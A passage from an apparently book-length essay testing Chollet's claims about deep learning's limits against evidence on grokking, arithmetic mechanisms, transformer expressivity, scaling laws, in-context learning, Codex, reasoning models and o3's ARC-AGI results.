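They also found that the network learned the trigonometric method gradually, even though its accuracy jumped suddenly. It first memorized the training sums, then slowly built the method alongside the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues had trained it with weight decay, which constantly shrinks all the weights, and this eventually removed the memorized answers. Accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply only during this removal. Without weight decay or something similar, the network did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise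 treats grokking as a competition between a part of the network that memorizes and a part that generalizes.

Later work suggests that the result holds in some other networks but not all. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tries to skip the long memorization phase by restricting the network so that it has less room for other solutions. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms for the same task.

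This counts against Chollet's explanation more than against his description. The network is a fixed chain of continuous transformations, and it learned an exact discrete rule from fewer than a third of the cases. But one could say that it found a manifold, the circle, and interpolates along it. If an exact algorithm can be interpolation in this sense, the claim that networks "only interpolate" does not rule out much.

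The network's ability is still narrow. Each of the 113 numbers has its own vector, so the network cannot take 114 as an input. The unseen sums came at random from the same table as the training sums, so getting them all right is far from adapting to something new.

### Rules of thumb, and sums that get longer

Large language models don't seem to have learned such a tidy method for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models released between 2021 and 2024, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and examined how the models produced the answer without writing out any steps.

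To find the parts that mattered, they ran the network on a second problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied the values from one part of it into the network's computation on the first problem. If this shifted the output toward the second problem's answer, they counted the part as important. The parts they identified this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the middle and late layers, about 200 units per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough.

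Most of these units follow simple rules of thumb. One becomes active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the inputs falls in a certain range, or to some other pattern in the inputs. No single unit can find the answer to 226 − 68, but many of them slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues could sort 91% of the important units into types like these. They described the model's method as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or a memorized table.

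They also looked at earlier stages in the training of one model. The same kind of rules appeared early and were gradually refined, with no sign of an exact method taking over later, as happens in grokking. This is probably because the small network was trained only on modular sums, each repeated thousands of times, while a language model's training data has arithmetic scattered among billions of pages of other text.

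The two mechanisms are more alike than they look, since the trigonometric network also adds up partial evidence for each answer. But its five pieces of evidence come from one formula that covers every case, whereas a bag of heuristics can miss some. Nikankin and colleagues chose problems that the models got right, with numbers small enough to be single tokens. Their study therefore does not measure how often the models were wrong, and it provides little evidence about newer models that write out their working.

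Sums with more digits than any in the training data are a harder test, because memorized cases and local rules are of little use there. McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, found that much of the difficulty lay in tracking each digit's position. A transformer receives each token together with a vector indicating its position. With the usual position vectors, the network has to learn which digits of the two numbers line up. McLeish and colleagues instead numbered the digits within each number, which makes them easy to match. Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could then add numbers with 100 digits and more.

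Another obstacle was the one that made Marcus's network fail on odd numbers. If no training sum has more than 20 digits, the vector for position 50 never changes during training, so the network has not learned how to use it. McLeish and colleagues avoided this by starting the count at a random number for each sum. A short sum might have its digits numbered from 1 or from 60, so all the vectors received some training.

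These models generalize well beyond their examples, so continuity does not prevent a network from learning to carry. But people worked out what the network was missing and supplied it, as designers do with convolutional layers. The result supports the weaker version of Chollet's argument, that ordinary training often produces the wrong program when several fit the examples.

### What a transformer can express

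Chollet also made the stronger claim that most programs cannot be expressed as deep learning models, however one trains them. The universal approximation theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns inputs of a fixed size. Transformers accept inputs of any length, and theorists have since worked out fairly precisely what these models can compute.

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes all the vectors through its layers in parallel. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions, a process called attention, and then transforms the result with a small, ordinary neural network. A model with 80 layers therefore performs 80 such rounds in a row, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

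*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys the results for transformers that answer in a single pass. Nearly all of the results show that these models can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve the problems in this class with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Some of the components can check whether a majority of their inputs are 1.

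TC⁰ includes parity, sorting, and adding and multiplying whole numbers. In addition problems, a circuit can work out all the carries at once, because a digit receives a carry exactly when some pair of digits to its right adds up to 10 or more and every pair in between adds up to at least 9. So these limits do not rule out sorting and addition, the two examples that Chollet uses most.

Other problems are very probably out of reach. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then reads out a long list of swaps. A program that tracks the ball through each swap can easily find it at the end, but no circuit in TC⁰ can do so for lists of every length, assuming a conjecture that most theorists believe. The limit affects only long lists, because a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which handles 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. For any given number of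 layers, however, this method stops working beyond some length.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, each new pass only has to look at the last position and the next swap, so the number of steps in a row grows with the amount of text the model writes. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can.

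The proofs work by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To take the next step, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then looks back for the last symbol written there.

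These results depend on several assumptions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while inputs become arbitrarily long.
- The precision of the numbers inside the network is limited. In Merrill and Sabharwal's analysis, the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the input length.
- The model has room to keep all its written steps in view, whereas real models have a maximum length.
- Every step is correct. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

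Like the universal approximation theorem, they don't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Theorists are still working out the limits in practice. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), for example, examines when a transformer can succeed without writing anything down.

Chollet's claim is therefore largely right for a network that answers in one pass, if the cup conjecture and others like it hold. Any program whose steps must be done in sequence, and whose number of steps grows with the input, will eventually be too long for such a network. The same network can express all practical programs if it can write and reread its own notes, which language models were already doing before the 2025 edition of his book.

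Chollet could fairly reply that such a system is no longer a continuous mapping, since choosing each token is a discontinuous step that affects everything after it. But then his claim about continuous mappings, even where it is true, does not limit what AI systems built around deep networks can compute. The important question is whether training can teach these systems which steps to write, as the developers of reasoning models set out to do.

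## Larger models trained without labels, 2020 to 2024

From 2020 to early 2024, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The training was self-supervised, so nobody had to label the text. The most concrete part of Chollet's 2017 claim, that deep learning depends on human-annotated data, therefore no longer held. It was less clear whether self-supervised training also changed how far networks could generalize.

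### Predicting the next token

The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over all the text.

A network needs more than grammar to get this average low. It needs some French to continue "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and some arithmetic to continue "48 plus 76 is". The web is full of translations, solved exercises and commented code that people wrote for their own purposes, so the training text contains many human answers without anyone having to collect and label a new dataset for each task.

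A network trained only in this way continues a text, which is not always what a user wants. Given a question, it may add three more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used human judgments to correct this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked its outputs from best to worst. A second network learned to give each output a score r, using the loss

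−ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the output that people preferred, r₂ is the score of the other one, and σ is the sigmoid function. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

The contractors' work covered only tens of thousands of prompts, but a large industry grew from it. In Deep Learning with Python, Chollet writes that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing language models' failures and suggesting better answers. He calls this a game of whack-a-mole that doesn't fix the underlying problem. Human labels still strongly influence how a model responds, though most of what it learns comes from unlabelled text.

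### What the scaling law predicts

Developers were willing to pay for larger models partly because they could predict the loss in advance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

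DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. The formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
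| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The smaller model, Chinchilla, should predict text better, and it did on all 19 text collections compared. The predicted difference means that Chinchilla gives the correct token a probability about 6% higher on average. Earlier work had advised developers to spend most of a larger budget on more weights, but Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing weights and text in the same proportion. Their results suggested about 20 tokens per weight.

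Their constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula with the printed constants fitted them badly. The original paper had rounded β too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The printed constants also implied about 70 tokens per weight, which contradicted the paper's advice. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the formula predicts losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower, but the gap is about half what the printed constants gave.

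The constants also depend on the data and on which models are included in the fit. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), A for models trained on Wikipedia was 4.26 million with one selection of training runs and 239 with another. The method is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per weight is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

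Even where the formula is accurate, its original constants imply that halving the second term takes about 8 times as many weights, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text.

The formula predicts an average over all text, so developers cannot use it to predict which abilities a model will have. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It did better in 51 subjects and the same in two, but worse in college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic.

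### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead put examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt, followed by a new case. The model continued the text without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

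On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, which matched or beat models trained specifically for the task. It scored 65.2% with examples on 374 analogy questions from the American SAT exam, on which college applicants averaged 57%. It was weak at some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

The examples in the prompt mattered most in artificial tasks. Brown and colleagues inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked GPT-3 for the original. It got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. Such strings are rare in ordinary text, so the model had probably learned at least part of the task from the prompt. It almost never restored a word written backwards, however many examples it saw.

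Arithmetic improved abruptly with model size. The version with 13 billion weights got about half of two-digit additions right. The full version got all of them right, along with 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit additions and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications. The scaling formula predicts only a small drop in loss between these two models, from about 2.09 to 2.00. Part of the jump may come from the scoring, since an answer counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 70% of the time gets a whole three-digit answer right 34% of the time, while 99% accuracy per digit gives 97%.

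Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorized the sums by searching its training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. They found only 17. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was doing some computation, though unreliably. Networks differ in how they do arithmetic internally, as the studies of modular addition and of Llama 3 found.

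### Codex and programs from descriptions

Chollet had predicted that no one could train a network to turn product descriptions into code, even with millions of examples. OpenAI's Codex came fairly close to doing this. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT models with up to 12 billion weights on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. Programmers often put a short description at the top of a function, so the code contained many pairs of descriptions and programs that nobody had prepared for training.

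"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (2021) tested Codex on 164 new problems, written by hand because solutions to existing ones were already online. Each problem gave a function's name and description, and a program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, an average of 7.7 per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. A version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions solved 37.7%.

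Codex's success rate fell quickly as problems required more steps. It had a 90% chance of writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, a 17% chance for one that adds up the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance for one that undoes a scrambling of three-letter groups. Repeated attempts improve these chances. If attempts are independent, a 17% chance per attempt gives an 84% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 0.5% chance gives 39% in 100 attempts. Codex solved 70.2% of all the problems at least once in 100 attempts, though someone still has to run tests to find out which attempts work.

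Codex showed that learning from descriptions paired with code worked much better than Chollet had expected. It did not strictly refute him, because these exercises were short and he had written about whole products. The best model listed in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) solved 69.5% of the same exercises at the first attempt. In 2026, models do most of the programming at some AI companies.

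### Retrieving a function or learning one

In Deep Learning with Python, Chollet writes that training has stored millions of small text-processing programs in the network, and that a prompt works like an address for retrieving one of them. For example, a model asked to explain sorting "like a pirate" retrieves stored information about sorting and then applies a stored pirate style. On this view, models don't learn new tasks from a prompt, and in-context learning fails whenever the network has no suitable program.

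Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found something similar to such an address. They gave GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, lists of word pairs that demonstrated a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They recorded the average output of each attention head, a part of the network that moves information between positions in the text. Then they shuffled the answers in the lists, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the heads' outputs one at a time with the recorded averages. They took the ten heads that did the most to restore the correct answers and added up those heads' average outputs. They called the resulting vector a function vector.

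They added this vector to the network's internal values while it processed a single word, with no examples. Over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2 model's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', adding the vector raised how often GPT-J gave the opposite of x from 0.3% to 67.7%.

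The vector triggers a procedure already in the network rather than supplying the answers itself, which matches Chollet's account. However, the six tasks included opposites, capital cities and French translations, which were certainly in the models' training data, so the experiment could hardly have found anything but retrieval. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) replicated the main findings with the newer Qwen3 models but could not get function vectors to work in Google's Gemma 3. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes similar vectors as recovering only part of the effect of real examples.

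In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) used functions instead of words to test whether a transformer can learn something new from a prompt. With one input, a prompt might include the examples "1 gives 3" and "2 gives 6", followed by 5, and the network has to work out that the rule is to multiply by 3. In their version, the output was the sum of 20 inputs, each multiplied by its own hidden number. They trained a small transformer from scratch on millions of such prompts, with new hidden numbers every time.

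Twenty examples are just enough to determine 20 hidden numbers. On functions it had not been trained on, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, close to that of least squares, the best standard method for this problem. Garg and colleagues ruled out that the network was retrieving a stored function. It had trained on 32 million sets of hidden numbers, but picking the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2. When they limited training to 10,000 sets, the network did about as well, while the best match would have given an error of 0.5.

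A network with fixed weights can therefore carry out a learning procedure on the examples in its prompt. But this one, like Lake and Baroni's network for made-up languages, had trained only on functions of the same type. It had stored a method for learning one family of rules, and it is not obvious that next-token prediction on web text produces such methods.

Evidence suggests that language models use a mixture of recognizing a task and learning it from the examples in the prompt. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* with 16 text classification datasets, where a task might be to label reviews as positive or negative. In one condition, they assigned the labels in the prompt at random, so the model could still recognize the task from the kind of text and labels but could learn nothing from the pairing. In another, they replaced the labels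 with numbers that had no fixed meaning, so the model had to learn the pairing from the examples.

With random labels, even the smallest models did better than guessing, and larger models and longer prompts hardly helped. With meaningless labels, small models did poorly and large ones kept improving. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary numbers as with real labels. Small models can thus recognize tasks they already know, while the ability to learn a new pairing of inputs with labels appears in larger models. This counts against Chollet's view that scaling brought no progress on adapting to novelty.

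The new pairing may still require little new learning, because a model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to learn that 0 now means "bad". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels, so that good reviews counted as negative. Large models could follow the reversal, while small ones ignored it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), though, found that LLaMA and Falcon models were usually less accurate with reversed labels than with normal ones, so what they had learned in training still interfered.

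Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, found counterexamples both to the idea that models simply select a known task and to the idea that they apply a general learning method. Their results fitted a third account, in which models combine several tasks they know. This is close to what Chollet calls recombination, which he says fixed models cannot do at all. He was less absolute in an interview quoted in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, where he placed language models and program search on one spectrum, with language models doing "very shallow search" over a huge memory.

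Brown and colleagues had also described a spectrum, from tasks that appear in the training data in the same form to skills learned entirely from the prompt. They thought the ability to translate had to come from training and the ability to unscramble words probably did not. They added that it was unclear how much people learn from scratch either.

### Familiar answers and altered problems

If language models rely on stored programs, their accuracy should fall when a problem becomes longer or less familiar but no harder in principle, and several studies from 2023 and 2024 found this drop.

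In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested language models on multiplication, which uses the same method for any number of digits. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but only 4% with four-digit numbers and none with five. They also trained GPT-3 further on a large number of worked products. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed almost completely at larger ones. Occasional slips would produce some of the decline in anyone's accuracy as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products, so someone who gets each right 95% of the time gets all 16 right only 44% of the time. But slips do not explain why GPT-3's accuracy fell so sharply beyond the sizes it had trained on.

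Reasoning models, which write out many more steps, raised this limit. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's o1 was fairly accurate at multiplying numbers of up to nine digits, while GPT-4o did poorly beyond four. In early 2025, Deng found that o3-mini could handle up to about 13 digits. People with pencil and paper also make more mistakes as the numbers get longer, so by then the failures looked less like a sign that the models lacked a method for multiplication.

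In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) varied how probable the answer was as a piece of text while keeping the task the same. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a message in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that "Stay" became "Fgnl". It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. A program that had learned the decoding procedure would do equally well on both, because the procedure is the same, but a network trained to predict likely text tends to produce likely answers. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with o1 in 2024, its accuracy was much higher but still ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

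In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems from a popular test into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though the best, such as GPT-4o, hardly changed. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added irrelevant remarks. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points in the weakest models and by about 17 in o1-preview. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people, some of whom would probably also assume that every number in a school problem is meant to be used.

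The simplest of these tests is a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o answered correctly about 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus about 43%, with most other models far behind. Chollet reports that models usually succeed with the numbers common online, such as three brothers and two sisters, and often fail with others. He gives a similar example from the first months of ChatGPT. When asked whether 10 kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier, it answered that they weigh the same, which is the right answer to the better-known version with one kilo of each.

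Famous riddles are poor for retesting models because developers can add them to the training data. A newer model that answers the Alice riddle may have learned about family relationships or only about this riddle. Much harder problems written after a model's training are more informative, and results on these have improved. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, note that reasoning systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They still maintain that such systems reason well only in areas that their training data cover sufficiently, and that people don't have this limit.

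### A 50,000-fold increase, and the case for scale

The best support for Chollet's view comes from ARC-AGI-1, his set of puzzles, each with its own unstated rule. He writes that developers scaled up language models roughly 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, while the models' scores on these puzzles rose from 0% to about 10%. Over the same period, similar models went from failing most written exams to passing many of them. Chollet concludes that those exams mostly test memory and that scaling had let the models memorize more.

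The 10% figure is for models listed as base LLMs on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard*, which answer in a single attempt without long reasoning. In a January 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, Chollet said that failing the test meant "a near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations".

This seems too strong for models that could learn to unscramble words from examples. The models also received the grids as text, which makes shapes hard to recognize. Chollet contrasts the 10% with the more than 95% he expects his readers to score, but ordinary people averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles in the largest study of them. Even so, a gap of more than 50 points after a 50,000-fold increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that size alone would soon produce human-level adaptation.

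In 2024, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* produced a much better result with a model of the same kind by having GPT-4o write many candidate programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. On a set of easier puzzles, this method scored 72%, compared with 85% for people. GPT-4o had therefore learned much that was useful for these puzzles but did not show in a single direct answer.

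Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, based his case for scale on 70 years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use more computing had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs that searched deeply beat those that encoded what grandmasters know. In speech recognition and computer vision, systems that learned from data replaced hand-designed rules. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge often helped at first but held back progress in the long run.

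Results from language models seemed to confirm this. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters predicted that the best score on MMLU would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% a year later. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022, using a design that was several years old. By contrast, the program that won the 2020 ARC contest relied on hand-written operations and could only solve ARC puzzles.

But the base models' failure on ARC-AGI-1 is not evidence against Sutton's argument, because he named two methods that make good use of computing, learning and search, and these models had scaled up only learning. Sutton also does not regard language models as a clear example of his argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they also depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge in their training text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake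 them.

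## Models that reason and adapt during the test, 2024 and 2025

The language models that scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 answered almost at once. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of what are now called reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Ordinary language models could already do some of this if a user added "think step by step" to the prompt. The new models were trained to do it, through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

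### Practice with an answer key

OpenAI did not publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained R1, a model with similar results. One round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The training program picks a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem whose answer is a number or a programming task with a set of tests.
2. The model writes several solutions. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so the solutions differ.
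3. The program gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Gradient descent makes the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less probable.

"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same problem. Each solution gets a number A, called its advantage, which sets how much it counts:

A = (r − average of r) / standard deviation of r

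Suppose 2 of 8 solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right solution gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The loss for a solution is −A · ln p, where p is the probability of the whole solution under the model. With A = 1, this would be the ordinary next-token loss, applied to text that the model wrote itself. Training therefore pulls the model towards the two right solutions and pushes it, less strongly, away from each of the six wrong ones. (In practice, the program also limits how far one round can move the weights.)

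A correct solution gets a larger advantage when fewer of the eight are correct. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.65, while if seven are right, each gets only +0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will get at least one right answer in only about 8% of groups of eight, so developers need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

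Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, even tokens in a mistake that the model later corrected. But over many problems, steps such as checking a result or going back to try another approach appear more often in successful solutions, so training makes them more common. People don't have to write examples of these steps for the model to copy. They still supply the problems and the answers or tests, which is a kind of annotation, but one answer can be used for any number of attempts. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether a solution is correct.

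Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same networks: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Both kinds could write the same total number of tokens, so the ordinary versions could make more attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, which suggests that the ability was there before the extra training. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics contest, and their lead was larger on the 2025 papers. Human contestants scored higher on the 2025 papers, so greater difficulty does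 not obviously explain the larger lead. The lead may have been smaller on the older problems because the ordinary models' training data included them.

### Changing the weights during the test

Reasoning models keep their weights fixed while they work on a problem, whereas another method, test-time training, changes a model's weights. For each ARC puzzle, the program briefly trains a language model further on that puzzle's examples. The adjusted model then predicts the answer grid, and the program restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

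Three examples are very little training data, so teams made more from them. A program can hold back each example in turn and treat it as the test, which makes three practice puzzles out of one. Turning and mirroring all the grids gives eight versions of each puzzle, or 24 in total, and swapping the colors gives many more. The rule changes along with the grids ("objects fall down" becomes "objects move left"), but it stays consistent within each practice puzzle. One team also used these changes to choose between candidate answers, preferring those that stayed the same when the program turned or recolored the puzzle.

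Test-time training did well in the 2024 ARC Prize, a contest on ARC-AGI-1 that Chollet organized with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. It offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. Programs had 12 hours to solve 100 secret puzzles on a single graphics processor without internet access. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,430 teams entered and that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI, the team with that score, had pioneered test-time training in 2023 but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code. The ARChitects won first place using a model with 8 billion weights.

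| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | 14% |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 18% |
| GPT-4o, writing thousands of programs per puzzle | 43% |
| The ARChitects, test-time training | 53.5% |
| MindsAI, test-time training | 55.5% |

The last two scores are from the contest itself. The others are from a separate set of 100 hidden puzzles, where entrants could spend about 1,000 times as much on computing.

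Chollet and colleagues wrote that no system predicting the answer grid with fixed weights had scored above 11%, and they took the gap as proof that the classical approach cannot handle new tasks. (Their own table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14%.) But test-time training is gradient descent on a continuous function, the procedure that Chollet criticized in 2017, and it adapted a network to a new rule from about three examples, which is far from a dense sample. However, a typical entry had already trained on ordinary text and on large collections of ARC-like puzzles, one of which held 400,000.

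In Chollet's view, both leading methods recombine stored pieces. Program search builds long combinations from a few basic operations, while test-time training makes shallow combinations of the vast number of functions already in a language model's weights. The two methods solved noticeably different puzzles, so teams gained by using both. Chollet and colleagues also reported that the test had a weakness, because the entries to the 2020 contest, which mostly searched by brute force, could together solve 49% of the secret puzzles.

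### o3 in December 2024

In early December 2024, Chollet and colleagues described ARC-AGI-1 as still unbeaten. On December 20, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, had scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation.

The smaller setting used 6 attempts per puzzle and the larger one used 1,024. Attempts in both settings used about 55,000 tokens each, so the extra computing went into more attempts rather than longer ones. *Deep Learning with Python* puts the cost at about $200 a puzzle for the 76% score and over $20,000 for the 88% score. These figures depend on the assumed price per token. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reported the first estimate for the smaller setting on the public puzzles, which works out to about $17 each.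 ARC Prize later recalculated its figures using the price of a more expensive model, o1-pro, and then the price of o3-pro. It now lists $26 a puzzle for the smaller setting and $4,560 for the larger one. Having a person solve a puzzle cost ARC Prize about $5.

Whether o3 reached human level depends on which people it is compared with. Its lower score is above the 64% that ordinary people averaged on the public evaluation puzzles, but the first two people to try the secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which was allowed because Chollet had published them for systems to learn from. ARC Prize did not test a version without that training, so it is unclear how much of the score came from practice on the format. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

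Chollet conceded that the result was "a genuine breakthrough" and that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered before. In his view, o3 fixed the central limitation of language models, their inability to recombine what they know when faced with something new. In the 2025 edition of his book, he wrote that o3 was the first AI model to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

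Chollet did not concede that o3 was AGI or that scaling had worked. He wrote that no amount of extra computing would have got these results from GPT-4, and he credited new ideas. Even at the setting that used more computing, o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find easy. He also objected to the cost and compared o3's performance to using a supercomputer to crack a code, though his 2019 formula for measuring intelligence had not included computing.

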